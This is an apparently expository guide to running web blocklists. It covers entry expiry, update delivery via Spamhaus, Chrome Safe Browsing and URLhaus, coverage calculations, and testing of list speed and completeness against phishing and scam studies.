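Harmful content can disappear quickly. Identity Digital, a company that runs many TLDs, says in its *Anti-Abuse Report Q3 2026* (2026) that it put 8,922 domains on temporary hold during the quarter, about 70% of them within 24 hours of a report. Public feeds can lag behind such changes. The TraceScope study began with 531 reachable addresses that PhishTank listed as verified and online. Its exclusion figures imply that at least 234 of these (44%) no longer showed the reported phishing page. Cloaking may explain some of these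 cases, but a maintainer who copies a public feed can still expect many stale entries.

Other cases are harder to interpret. In *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning persists after hosting migration*, a forum post from 2026, a site owner describes warnings on five domains that continued after a move to a new server. Google's tools showed no problem with the domains. The owner blames the previous host's reputation, but one of the sites resells access to other companies' AI services, which could look deceptive regardless of the host. A maintainer who records the reason and date for each entry could settle such a dispute quickly.

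Deleting every entry after a fixed time is the simplest rule, but it unblocks sites that are still harmful. Spamhaus's DBL entries, by contrast, usually expire after the associated activity stops, and one of its IP lists drops an address a set number of hours after the last detection. If a list blocks sites for their content, the maintainer has to revisit them. Spamhaus advises link shorteners to check a link when someone creates it and again a day or a week later, and the same schedule is a sensible start for a blocklist entry. The following rule extends that schedule, and its intervals are a starting point to adjust with experience.

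| What the maintainer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The harmful content is still there | Keep the entry. Check one day and seven days after listing, then every 30 days |
| The content is gone or the site doesn't load | Keep the entry for now. Check again the same day from a different network, then after 7 and 30 days. Remove the entry if every check is clean |
| The domain has a new owner | Treat it as a new candidate, and remove the entry within a day unless the new site is also harmful |
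| The content returns after removal | Relist at once, and require 60 clean days before the next removal |

Suppose the maintainer lists a domain on 1 March. The content is still there on 2 and 8 March, but on 7 April the site returns an error. A second check that day, over a home internet connection, gets the same result, as do checks on 14 April and 7 May. The maintainer removes the entry after the last check, on the same day. The block lasted 30 to 60 days longer than necessary, depending on when the site went down between the 8 March and 7 April checks.

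Removing the entry after the first clean check would be risky, although it would save those last 30 days. TraceScope missed 16 of the 46 phishing sites that analysts sent it, and at that rate a single check would wrongly clear 35% of the sites that were still harmful. Repeated checks aren't independent, because a site that recognises a checker once will probably recognise it again. Four checks in a row would therefore probably clear more than the 1.5% expected if they were independent. Changing the network and the browser between checks is more useful than adding identical checks.

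The maintainer should keep checking the domain every 30 days for a year after removal. If the content returned on 20 May, the maintainer would find it 17 days later, at the 6 June check. Weekly checks would cut the longest possible delay to seven days.

Blocklist maintainers need to check separately whether a listed domain has changed owners. Suppose its registration lapses and a bakery then buys the name. The new registration date will be later than the date the domain was listed, so the old evidence no longer applies. A private sale can leave the registration date unchanged, so a change of nameservers should also prompt an early check. This change doesn't prove a sale, since an attacker can change nameservers too.

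Checking every entry on a 2,000-entry list once every 30 days means about 67 checks a day, which would cost around $16 a day at TraceScope's median price. The same schedule for the 23.7 million domains in Interisle's latest yearly count would need 790,000 checks a day and cost about $190,000 a day. Expiry on a list that large has to be based mainly on traffic, while rereading every site each month is affordable for a small list of document sites.

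## Delivering updates often enough

A new entry protects nobody until it reaches the blocking software, which can either keep a local copy of the list and refresh it at intervals or query a central list at every visit. A hybrid keeps a local copy and also queries the central list about sites it doesn't recognise. Google Safe Browsing offers developers all three designs, and Google's *How To Guides* compares them.

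| | Local copy | Query at every visit | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device stores | Known unsafe sites | Recent answers only | Known unsafe sites and likely safe ones |
| When it contacts the server | When a site matches the local copy | At every visit, unless it has a recent answer | When a site isn't on the likely-safe list, or matches the local copy |
| When a new entry takes effect | At the next refresh | At once | At once, except on sites that the likely-safe list covers |
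| Main drawback | Misses the newest sites | Slower, with more network traffic | Harder to build |

Querying at every visit also raises a privacy problem, because the operator of the central list could learn which sites each person opens.

### Spamhaus's lists by DNS query

Spamhaus delivers its lists mainly through DNS queries. A mail server puts the domain it wants to check in front of the list's name and looks up the result as if it were a hostname. If the list contains the domain, the reply is a code that looks like an IP address, usually 127.0.0.2, and a text record can give the reason for the listing (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). If not, the lookup finds nothing.

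How quickly a new listing reaches users depends on which servers they query. On Spamhaus's free public mirrors, a new listing takes one to 15 minutes to appear, and a resolver may reuse an answer for 60 seconds, according to Spamhaus's *DNSBL Access Comparison Table*. Its Data Query Service, which has free and paid versions, adds listings in real time and lets resolvers reuse an answer for only one second. Spamhaus has since renamed the service, according to its *Blocklists via DNS Query*. Customers can also query a local copy on their own servers, using Spamhaus's *Rsync Protocol* to transfer only the changes since the last update.

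Spamhaus' *Using DQS with Rspamd* argues that even a one-minute delay matters against spammers who send in short bursts. In tests by Virus Bulletin, which compares security products, the Data Query Service caught up to 42% more spam than the public mirrors. Spamhaus attributes most of the gain to faster updates. However, the service also includes lists that the mirrors lack, such as the Zero Reputation Domain list, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

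### How Chrome's real-time check works

Until March 2024, Chrome's standard protection compared each site with a list on the user's device that updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google had found that most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes, so many appeared and disappeared between updates. The list had also grown too large for some devices. Chrome's opt-in Enhanced mode already made real-time checks, but it sends Google the addresses that users visit. Google therefore designed a real-time check for standard mode that hides those addresses from Google.

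Google's *Real Time Mode* and an article by 9to5Google describe the steps:

1. Chrome makes several shortened versions of the page's address by dropping parts of the hostname and path. This lets an entry for a whole domain or folder match every page inside it. Chrome then converts each version into a hash, a 32-byte string that serves as a fingerprint.
2. It looks for these hashes in the global cache, a downloaded list of sites that are probably safe. If it finds one, it skips the real-time query and checks the address against the local list of unsafe sites.
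3. If the global cache has no match, Chrome looks in its local cache for a recent answer from the server. Each answer has an expiry time.
4. If it has no recent answer, it cuts each hash down to its first four bytes, encrypts these prefixes so that only Google can read them, and sends them to a relay. Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, runs the relay, which removes the user's IP address and passes the prefixes on.
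5. Google's server decrypts the prefixes and returns the full hash of every unsafe address that begins with one of them.
6. Chrome compares these with the full hashes of the page's address and shows a warning if any match.

Fastly sees the user's IP address but can't read the prefixes, and Google reads them without seeing the address. A prefix also doesn't identify a page with certainty, because many web addresses share each of the roughly 4.3 billion possible prefixes.

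The global cache saves time but can delay warnings. If it contains a hosting platform's whole domain, a new phishing page on that platform gets only the local check, so no warning appears until the next refresh. Phishers use such platforms heavily, so the choice of sites for the global cache is important.

Even with a local copy, mistaken entries can stop causing warnings sooner than new entries arrive. Unrelated addresses can share a hash prefix, so a match on the device isn't enough to trigger a warning. In Google's *Local List Mode*, the device sends the prefix to the server and warns the user only if the server returns the full hash. If Google removes an entry by mistake or after an appeal, the warnings stop once any saved answers expire, even on devices that haven't refreshed their copy.

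In *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, Li and Bawa (2024) forecast at launch that the real-time check would block 25% more phishing attempts. Faster updates account for only part of that expected gain, since the server's list can also contain entries that wouldn't fit on a phone.

Chrome still uses the local list in Incognito mode, as Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* explains. Google is now developing real-time checks for Incognito and Guest modes, according to *Google Plans Chrome Incognito Safe Browsing Security Fix* (Ofonagoro, 2026). IT之家's *谷歌拟为Chrome无痕/访客模式加入实时安全检查，防范钓鱼网站* (2026) reports that the new checks will cover both standard and Enhanced protection.

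### The current Safe Browsing API and its terms

Other developers can use the same design through version 5 of the Safe Browsing API. In version 4, a device with a local list allowed any site that wasn't on the list. Google's *Overview* calls the new approach "check-by-default", because the device queries the server about any site outside the global cache. The privacy relay is optional. Developers can also send complete addresses through a simpler method, but the terms then allow Google to use the addresses and share them with third parties.

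Devices that keep a local copy download only the additions and removals since their last update. They check the result against a checksum from the server, a short code that reveals copying errors, and download the whole list again if the two don't match. Google's *Local Database* also requires devices to wait for a period the server sets before updating again.

The API is free, but Google's *Permitted Use* limits it to "not for sale or revenue generating purposes". Commercial users need a separate product, Web Risk, so a company that sells a browsing agent would probably have to use that. Warnings must use cautious words such as "suspected", and developers must tell users that the service misses some dangerous sites and flags some safe ones.

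Google's *Terms of Service* also forbids applications from blocking or warning about a listed site unless they have received updated information from Google within the past 30 minutes. This protects owners who have cleaned up their sites, but applications can't keep using an old copy of the list to block sites when updates stop.

### URLhaus's feeds

URLhaus collects web addresses that distribute malware. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch launched it in March 2018, and abuse.ch's *URLhaus* now describes the service as a joint platform with Spamhaus. URLhaus publishes the same data in several forms, described in abuse.ch's *URLhaus API* and *URLhaus Feeds*.

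| Feed | Update interval | What it contains | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response policy zone, a blocklist format for resolvers | 5 minutes | Domains with malware that is online or that URLhaus added in the past 48 hours, except the million most popular sites | Blocking |
| Rules for the network monitors Snort and Suricata | 5 minutes | Exact addresses that are online or that URLhaus added in the past 10 days | Detecting or blocking connections |
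| Signatures for the virus scanner ClamAV | 1 minute | Mainly addresses that are online | Rejecting or quarantining mail |
| Plain list of addresses | 5 minutes | Every malware address URLhaus knows | Searching logs, or blocking |
| Feeds by country, network or TLD | Users may fetch them every 10 minutes | All matching addresses, online or not | Helping network operators and registries clean up |

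Blocking everything in the country, network and TLD feeds would cut off sites whose owners removed the malware long ago, and abuse.ch warns against using these feeds for blocking. The response policy zone avoids most of this problem by dropping a domain once its malware is offline and 48 hours have passed since the listing. For example, if URLhaus adds a site at noon on Monday and the owner cleans it up on Tuesday, the domain leaves the zone at noon on Wednesday.

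The response policy zone excludes the million most popular sites to avoid blocking hosting platforms and file-sharing services, so it misses any malware hosted there. The feeds of exact addresses can cover those cases. A host file for home blocking tools such as Pi-hole follows the same rules as the zone.

### How to calculate coverage

A simple formula shows how much a given delay reduces a blocklist's protection. Suppose sites stay online for an average time m, the listing delay is d, and the refresh interval is T. If a site is equally likely to vanish in the next minute however long it has been up, lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a site is still online after time t is exp(−t/m).

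The block takes effect after the listing delay plus a wait for the next refresh, which can be anything from zero to T with equal probability. If the wait is w, the chance that the site is still online is exp(−(d + w)/m). Averaging this over all waits from zero to T gives:

coverage = exp(−d/m) × (m/T) × (1 − exp(−T/m))

Coverage is both the share of sites still online when the block arrives and the share of all sites' combined online time that the list blocks. The two are equal because, under the exponential assumption, a site that survives until the block has the same expected remaining lifetime as a new one. If users query the central list at every visit, T is effectively zero and coverage is exp(−d/m).

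Li and Bawa of Google put the average lifetime of unsafe sites at under 10 minutes, and Google's *Migration From V4* reports that 60% of attack sites lasted less than 10 minutes as of 2021. Both figures roughly fit an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, in which 63% of sites disappear within 10 minutes. For malware sites, abuse.ch (2019) reported an average lifetime of 8 days, 10 hours and 24 minutes. The table applies the formula to both means.

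| Mean lifetime | Listing delay | Refresh interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | 30 minutes | 32% |
| 10 minutes | None | 60 minutes | 17% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 12% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Query at every visit | 37% |
| 8 days 10 hours | None | 1 day | 94% |
| 8 days 10 hours | None | 1 hour | 99.8% |
| 8 days 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day | 84% |
| 8 days 10 hours | 1 day | 1 hour | 89% |

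For the 10-minute sites, a maintainer with a 30-minute refresh interval gains more from switching to queries at every visit than from listing sites instantly if the current listing delay is under about 11.5 minutes. If the delay is longer, instant listing helps more. With a 60-minute interval, the break-even delay is about 18 minutes.

Priorities differ for sites that last a week or more. When the listing delay d and the refresh interval T are both short compared with the site lifetime m, coverage is roughly 1 − (d + T/2)/m, so cutting an hour from the listing delay helps as much as cutting two hours from the refresh interval. A maintainer who takes a day to list malware sites and refreshes daily can raise coverage from 84% to 89% by refreshing hourly. This is worth doing because it usually requires only an inexpensive schedule change. Going from hourly to five-minute refreshes adds less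 than a quarter of a percentage point, while listing sites immediately would add almost 11 points. Further money should therefore go into finding and checking sites faster.

### Where the formula misleads

The 10-minute figures overstate what Google could gain from real-time checks. Moving from a 30-minute refresh to a live query should roughly triple the share of phishing blocked under the formula, and moving from a 60-minute refresh should multiply it by six, but Google expected an increase of only 25%. A longer listing delay can't explain this gap, because it reduces coverage by the same factor before and after the change.

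A better explanation is that a minority of sites last much longer than the rest. Suppose, with invented lifetimes, that 70% of sites last five minutes on average and 30% last five hours. About 61% then vanish within 10 minutes, close to Google's figure. With hourly refreshes and no listing delay, a block arrives in time for only 33% of sites, but it covers 88% of all sites' combined online time because the long-lived sites account for most of that time. A live query would increase the blocked time by 14%. A local list can therefore miss most sites and still prevent most of the danger.

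Google's analysis also suggests that refresh intervals are the smaller part of the problem. With version 4 of the API, a typical device took 20 to 50 minutes to get the latest list, and Google attributes 25 to 30% of missed phishing protection to this delay. The other 70 to 75% must have other causes, such as sites that Google found late or never found. The formula leaves out sites that nobody finds, so if a maintainer finds only 60% of malicious sites, every coverage figure has to be multiplied by 0.6. Once clients can query a list live, better discovery will probably help more than any further change to delivery.

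The malware average covers similar variation. In January 2019 the average reaction time was about 22 hours at one Italian network and 53 days at China Unicom. abuse.ch's average of 8.4 days may also be too low, possibly because it includes only sites that hosting companies had already taken down. People submitted about 300 sites a day, so an 8.4-day average would put roughly 2,500 online at any time. URLhaus counted 4,000 to 5,000, which implies an average of 13 to 17 days. Longer lifetimes would make the refresh interval matter even less.

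When traffic is uneven, a blocklist can miss a much larger share of a site's visits than of its time online. Suppose half of a malware site's visitors arrive in the first hour, after a wave of spam, and the rest are spread over the following week. Even with no listing delay, an hourly refresh misses an average of half the first hour's visits, or 25% of the total, but well under 1% of the site's online time. A five-minute refresh misses about 2% of the visits. This is a good reason for abuse.ch to update its mail-filter signatures every minute even though the sites last for days. A maintainer who can see when visits occur should calculate coverage from those times instead of from site lifetimes.

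### When the list server doesn't answer

If the software can't reach the central list, it must either allow the page (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Safe Browsing fails open. Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode* describes the design without a local list, in which the device treats a page as safe if the query returns an error.

The hybrid falls back on its local list, but this helps only with some failures. If Fastly's relay is down or an employer's firewall blocks it, Chrome can check the local list and contact Google directly to confirm a match. If Google's server is unreachable, Chrome can't confirm the match, and under the published procedure it treats the page as safe unless an answer saved from an earlier query triggers a warning.

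An outage can also delay updates after the server has recovered. Under the rules for version 4 in Google's *Request Frequency*, a device waits 15 to 30 minutes after its first failed request. The wait doubles with each further failure, up to 24 hours. Its exact length is random so that devices don't all return at once and overload the server again. If an outage lasts an hour, a device could fail for the third time just before it ends and then wait another two hours, going almost three hours without an update.

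Failing open is the sensible choice for a browser. According to Li and Bawa, Safe Browsing assesses more than 10 billion web addresses and files a day and shows more than 3 million warnings, or about one warning for every 3,300 checks. If every check failed closed for an hour, Google would block roughly 125,000 dangerous visits or downloads along with more than 400 million others, and people would probably turn the protection off.

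During an outage, a maintainer can also keep blocking sites using the last good copy, if the list's terms allow it. An old copy is more useful when malicious sites stay online longer. If malware sites last 8 days 10 hours on average, a complete day-old copy still covers 89% of those now online, and a week-old copy covers 44%. If they last 10 minutes on average, an hour-old copy covers less than 1%. Old copies also keep blocking sites that the maintainer has since cleared, so they need an age limit.

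Software can also respond to uncertainty with a warning. According to Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, Google added a milder warning to Enhanced mode in October 2026 for sites that resemble known scams but that it isn't sure about. A browser could show a similar warning for unfamiliar sites when its list is out of date. A browsing agent can also wait a few minutes and try again. An agent using a list of weapons-relevant sources could keep blocking everything on its last good copy, open sites it has recently checked, and postpone unfamiliar ones until the server responds.

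A mail server can mistake a blocklist's error code for an ordinary answer. Spamhaus's public mirrors return error codes for a mistyped list name, too many queries, or a query through a public resolver. These codes start with 127, like the codes for a listed domain. *Using our public mirrors?* (Spamhaus, 2021) warns that a mail server that misreads them may reject all its mail or filter none of it. According to Spamhaus, mail servers on Microsoft's infrastructure face this risk because the mirrors answer their queries with an error code.

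Lists that have closed can cause the same damage. In CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015), a list operator describes trying to get the attention of people whose mail servers kept sending badly formed queries. Long delays and dead nameservers didn't work, so the last resort was to answer every query as if the address were on the list, which makes the mail server reject all mail. Published guidance for list operators advises against this because of the disruption.

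A maintainer can catch both problems with two permanent test names, one that is always on the list and one that never is. The blocking software looks up both every few minutes. If the first comes back as clean or the second as blocked, the software replaces the server's answers with its last good copy of the list and alerts a person.

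## Testing whether a list keeps up

A maintainer needs data from outside the list to judge whether it is fast and complete enough. Five measures cover most of the possible problems.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Listing delay | Time from a site going live to its entry on the list |
| Share ever listed | Harmful test sites that the list adds within a fixed period, divided by all harmful test sites |
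| Share listed while live | The same, counting only sites still online when the block reaches users |
| Wrong entries | Share of current entries that were never harmful |
| Stale entries | Share of current entries whose harmful content has gone |

The second and third measures can differ greatly for short-lived sites. In the DarkDNS study, most of the transient domains that appeared on blocklists were added only after they had been deleted.

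The fixed period matters because a list looks better the longer the tester waits. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) checked each list every 10 minutes for a week after the site first appeared in the researchers' data. Measuring from discovery understates the delay. Lim and colleagues measured from registration, which overstates the delay for any domain that sat idle. For a domain that an attacker bought, a maintainer can measure from both points and treat the true delay as between the two results.

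### Why the test sites have to come from elsewhere

A list checked against its own entries scores 100%, because the sites it missed aren't in the test. The score is also too high if the test sites come from a feed that the list imports.

Pooling many lists only partly solves this. When Chiba and colleagues searched for the rest of each phishing campaign, they found 77,391 new addresses and checked them with VirusTotal's 90 security engines. At least one engine flagged 62,321, and none flagged the other 15,070. These unflagged addresses could be phishing sites that every engine missed or harmless sites the search picked up by mistake. Adding more scanners can't resolve that uncertainty, so a person has to check a sample.

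### A test on 4,042 scam sites

In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built a large independent test set with AI agents that investigate suspected scam sites. From 1 to 28 October 2026, they took new domains from a live stream of certificate logs. Of 21.7 million domains, 552,809 had a website that loaded. The agents flagged 4,054 of these, and people confirmed 4,042 as scams.

The researchers reported all 4,042 sites to four protection systems and to the hosting providers as soon as they found them. They then kept visiting each site for seven days in browsers running those systems.

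| | When found | After seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |
| Site no longer available | 17.7% | 41.3% |

At the start, at least one of the four systems blocked 27.5% of the sites.

It is unclear how much of the later rise came from the reports, because the researchers reported every site and had no unreported group for comparison. Google's coverage grew by about 675 sites, and Google confirmed that a report had helped in 83 cases, so reports could account for anywhere from 12% to 100% of the rise. Reporting a random half of the sites would have narrowed this range, but it would have left people who visited the other half less protected. *PhishLang* (2024) has the same limitation. Its researchers reported every phishing address that a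 system had missed, and Safe Browsing's coverage of one evasive type rose from 35% to 73%.

Google still hadn't listed 67% of the sites after a week, but many of those had gone offline by then and were no longer dangerous. The published totals imply that between 26% and 59% of the 4,042 sites were both online and unlisted.

The type of scam made a large difference. Safe Browsing initially blocked 44.1% of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details, but only 7.9% of the other 3,108, such as fake shops and investment schemes. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that start with a message, found that Safe Browsing listed 15.6% of 135 scam sites. In ReDence, the figure for job scams was 10.9% of 367 sites. With only 135 sites, the *Anansi* figure could be off by six percentage points either way by chance, so the two results are compatible.

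To estimate how many scams their own system had missed, Kaur and colleagues also examined 2,000 of the 548,755 sites it had cleared and found one scam. That rate suggests about 270 missed scams in total, but with only one case found, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 1,500. The human check could also have missed scams, since experienced reviewers in another part of the study correctly identified only 37 of 60 scams with up to two minutes per site.

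### Planted test sites

Testers who build their own phishing sites know exactly when each one went live and can change one feature at a time. For *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues made 2,862 harmless copies of PayPal's login page, with PayPal's permission, and launched them in six rounds from May 2019. They registered the domains six months ahead and named them with random English words, so that neither age nor name would reveal the sites as phishing. They also showed their own monitoring machines a harmless page instead of the login page, in case those visits alerted the lists.

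For most batches, the team reported each site at launch to Google, several other organisations and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools phishing reports. It then checked the lists at least every 10 minutes for a week. In desktop Chrome, Safe Browsing blocked 92.9% of the plain sites, typically in just under an hour. When the team reported only a shortened link that redirected to the site, Safe Browsing blocked 86.1% and took almost three hours. No list blocked any of the sites that stayed blank until the visitor moved the mouse.

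These results show how lists respond to a report, but give little evidence of whether they would have found the sites themselves. The team tested part of this by reporting some batches to only one organisation. Safe Browsing blocked 98.1% of the sites reported only to the APWG, but 16.2% of those reported only to PayPal. A list's coverage can therefore depend heavily on who passes reports to it.

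Repeating the test also revealed a breakdown. Safe Browsing blocked all 54 plain sites in each of the first two rounds but only 35 of 54 (64.8%) in September 2019, and two other lists dropped as well. The likely main cause was a fault at PayPal, whose system had stopped visiting most of the sites reported to it. PayPal fixed the fault after the researchers pointed it out. Batches of 54 sites are too small to measure coverage precisely but large enough to reveal a drop of this size.

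Planted sites can also test for stale entries. After the last round, the researchers replaced every page with an error message and kept watching the lists. The earliest removal came 29 days after they had reported the site. An older study, *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (2019), followed addresses from Twitter and found over 1,000 malware addresses and over 1,000 deceptive ones still on Google's list when the 150-day study ended. Those entries were stale only if the sites had become harmless, so a test has to revisit the pages rather than rely on the age of an entry.

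### How much time a list has

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured when victims arrive at phishing pages. Many of these pages load images from the company they imitate or send victims to its real site, so the company's logs record the visits. One large financial company's logs showed 4.8 million visits by its customers to phishing pages in the year to September 2019.

The 21-hour average for a phishing campaign comes from these logs. Anti-phishing organisations detected the average campaign almost nine hours after its first victim. By then, 63% of the people whose accounts attackers later misused had visited the phishing pages. Browser warnings then took time to spread. Phishing was still 72% as effective an hour after detection as it was just before, and 44% as effective after two hours. The logs covered only about 39% of the known phishing hostnames imitating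 the company, so the 21-hour average may not hold for pages that load nothing from the real site.

The largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, so a maintainer with traffic data should calculate what share of visits the list blocks, as well as what share of sites.

*INFERMAL* measured how long phishing domains stay up after a blocklist adds them, using data from August 2023 to January 2024. The researchers checked each domain 5, 15 and 30 minutes after listing, then hourly for a few hours, and then less often for a month. The 768 domains they reported to registrars came down no sooner than the ones they didn't report, lasting 70 minutes on average compared with 61, perhaps because registrars already follow the same blocklists.

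These averages leave out the domains that last longest, because the study kept only those that a registrar or registry disabled within the month. Lim and colleagues, who used daily zone files and a different set of domains, found that phishing domains disappeared an average of 11.5 days after detection. But if a domain lasts only an hour after listing, a tester who checks once a day can't tell whether the block reached users before the registrar acted.

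### Comparing lists with each other

Comparing lists takes less work than building a test set, but the result depends on which list is the reference. Lim and colleagues took phishing domains that the APWG had already detected and measured how much later those domains appeared on six other lists.

| List | Median delay after the APWG | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| PhishStats | 2.3 days | 141.9 days |
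| Malware-filter | 3.7 days | 255.6 days |
| OpenPhish | 4.1 days | 257.9 days |
| PhishTank | 4.4 days | 167.7 days |
| Phishing.Database | 64.4 days | 388.5 days |
| Phishunt | 930.8 days | 676.1 days |

The mean delays are long because a few extreme delays raise them. If a list adds nine domains three days late and a tenth 900 days late, the median delay is three days and the mean is about 93.

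Many of the extreme delays probably arise because the researchers collected the APWG's list from July 2021 but the others only from 31 May 2024. If the APWG listed a domain in January 2022 and the researchers first saw it on OpenPhish in June 2024, the comparison counts OpenPhish as almost two and a half years late. But OpenPhish may also have listed the domain in 2022, before the researchers began collecting its list, or someone may have hacked the same site again.

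The head start also helps explain why the APWG came out ahead of every other list. Its list is still far from complete, since the other six lists supplied 68,673 domains that it lacked in only five months of collection, out of 765,910 different domains across all seven. A fairer comparison would start collecting every list on the same day, include only sites that appear after that, and count how often each list is first. The medians of two to four days are less sensitive to extreme cases, but they may still overstate the usual delay.

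Checking lists against real traffic shows what they would block for users. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* used a week of lookups from a research and education network in June 2025. Together, the three free lists it tested matched 0.18% of the names people looked up, and only 30 names were on more than one list.

This doesn't measure coverage, because nobody established which of the looked-up names were harmful. The copies of the lists were also four to twelve days older than the lookups, so they couldn't contain sites that appeared in between. The researchers attribute the low overlap partly to the curators' different ideas of what counts as a threat. One curator blocked a popular domain that another deliberately left off its list. For a maintainer, such a trial is mainly useful for finding wrong entries before they affect users, by checking the most visited names that the list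 would block.

Paid feeds don't overlap much more than free ones. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared threat data feeds from two leading commercial vendors in *A different cup of TI?* The feeds include IP addresses and file fingerprints as well as domains. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors said they tracked, the feeds overlapped by an average of 2.5% to 4.0%. The few shared items appeared in one feed an average of a month before the other. Both feeds also had almost nothing in common with four large free ones. Across all the data, 13.0% of the first vendor's items were in the second's feed, but only 1.3% of the second's were in the first's, according to a passage quoted in LARGnet's *The added value of threat intelligence*. The second feed must therefore have been about ten times as large, so the first could not have matched more than about a tenth of it.

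The researchers' summary, *Commercial threat intelligence*, concludes that the vendors probably see very little of the activity they claim to track. The reasoning resembles a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose list A has 1,000 harmful sites, list B has 500, and 100 are on both, so A contains 20% of B's sites. If the two lists were compiled independently from the same population, A probably contains about 20% of all harmful sites, which puts the total at about 5,000.

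Both conditions often fail. If one list covers malware and the other phishing, they can have no sites in common even if each is nearly complete. If both import the same feed, or both find mainly the easiest sites to spot, they will overlap heavily but can still miss most malicious sites. The case against the two vendors is stronger because they were tracking the same groups, though they may have watched different victims.

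When two lists have little overlap, the second will add many entries to the first. A maintainer can find out whether those entries are worth having by checking a random sample of the sites that only the second list contains.

### A monthly test for a small team

Two or three people can estimate all five measures each month from a sample of harmful sites and a sample of the list's entries.

1. Choose a source of suspected sites that the list doesn't use, such as another organisation's user reports. Take about 480 at random as they arrive, or 16 a day. Of the 111 addresses that analysts sent Zhang and colleagues, 46 were live phishing sites when checked. At that rate, 480 candidates yield about 200 live harmful sites.
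2. Have a program save each page on arrival and look up the site in a user's copy of the list, so that delivery delays count. The program repeats both checks every hour for two days and then daily until the seventh day.
3. Have a reviewer judge each saved page without knowing whether the list contains the site. A second reviewer takes the unclear cases.
4. Keep the test sites from the people who maintain the list until the seven days are over, then add the ones they missed. If waiting could seriously harm someone, report each missed site after the first lookup and score only that lookup.
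5. Draw 200 random entries from the current list and check whether each site is harmful now and, if not, whether it ever was.

About 310 of the 480 candidates should still be online. Judging those and the 200 entries at two minutes each takes 17 hours a month, plus time for the unclear cases.

Suppose a list adds 130 of 200 harmful sites within a week, 110 of them while the site is still up. It has then listed 65% of the sites within the week, and 55% while they were live. The median listing delay should cover all 200 sites, with the 70 unlisted ones counted as longer than seven days. A median for only the 130 listed sites would improve if the list stopped adding sites that it now adds late.

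With n test sites and a measured share p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is 50%.

| Live harmful sites in the test | Margin of error at 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 200 | ±7 |
| 400 | ±5 |

The 55% in the example therefore means between 48% and 62%. A change from one month to the next has to be about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The maintainer of a list on a narrow subject may not have 200 new harmful sites to test each month, but can pool three months of about 67 sites each to get the same seven-point margin once a quarter.

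The formula works poorly for wrong entries because their share should be close to zero. If the reviewers find no wrong entries among the 200, the maintainer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1.5%. If they find four, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 5%.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in which sites are sampled. A biased source can distort the result far more. Going by the ReDence results, Safe Browsing would have scored 44% on a test made up entirely of sites that steal login details, and 8% on one made up of other scams. The maintainer should keep the same mix of sources every month, and report separate figures for each kind of site if there are enough of them.

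A few planted pages can reveal failures between the monthly tests. The maintainer can publish a harmless page with an invented phrase, add the phrase to the list's usual searches, and instruct the checkers to list any page that contains it. If such pages normally appear in users' copies of the list within two days but one month they don't, some stage of the update process has broken.

The reviewers should also read through the sites the list missed. If 40 of the 70 are on the same hosting platform, the maintainer can search that platform next.

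## Who does the work and how organisations share lists

Software can do most of the checking for a malware or phishing list, because scanners can recognise malicious files and fake login pages. Lists of child abuse images or terrorist material depend much more on people, who have to judge what a page shows or means. Maintainers also have to limit who sees these lists, since a complete list would help anyone looking for the material. A list of weapons-relevant sources would also need human judgement and restricted access.

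### Volunteers and pooled lists

According to abuse.ch, 265 security researchers around the world submitted the roughly 300 malware sites a day that URLhaus received in its first ten months. That averages little more than one site a day each. If finding and submitting a site took five minutes, the total would be 25 hours of work a day, or more than four full-time jobs over a seven-day week. URLhaus got this work for free, probably because many contributors already came across malware in their own jobs.

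Some users now pay Spamhaus for live access to URLhaus and abuse.ch's other collections through *abuse.ch Real-Time Feeds*. The price depends on how the customer uses the data.

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a much larger volunteer effort with over 4,000 members, published a free blocklist to counter online threats that exploited the pandemic. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found that the coalition mostly collected data the security industry already had. Many domains that members submitted never reached the blocklist, because the coalition relied on automated checks that used VirusTotal with a high threshold.

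The threshold kept false alarms rare, but the list shifted towards ordinary phishing, which other lists already covered. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains were related to COVID-19. These were the most useful, because existing detection systems had already identified only 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

The same check would work even worse for a weapons-relevant list. VirusTotal's scanners look for malware and phishing, and a page of technical text normally contains neither, so the check would reject nearly every valid submission. Pooling submissions would help only if people who understood the subject judged them.

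### The Internet Watch Foundation's list

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. Internet companies set it up in 1996 under government pressure, and it has run a blocking list since 2004 (McIntyre, 2018, *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom*). The list consists mainly of single pages and images, and it includes a whole domain only if the entire site is devoted to such material.

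The table combines figures from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Dynamic Lists*, its earlier page *IWF URL List*, its *Annual Report 2025* and its *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* for the year to March 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports assessed | 424,047 | 451,210 |
| Reports confirmed as criminal material or leading to it | 291,273 | 311,610 |
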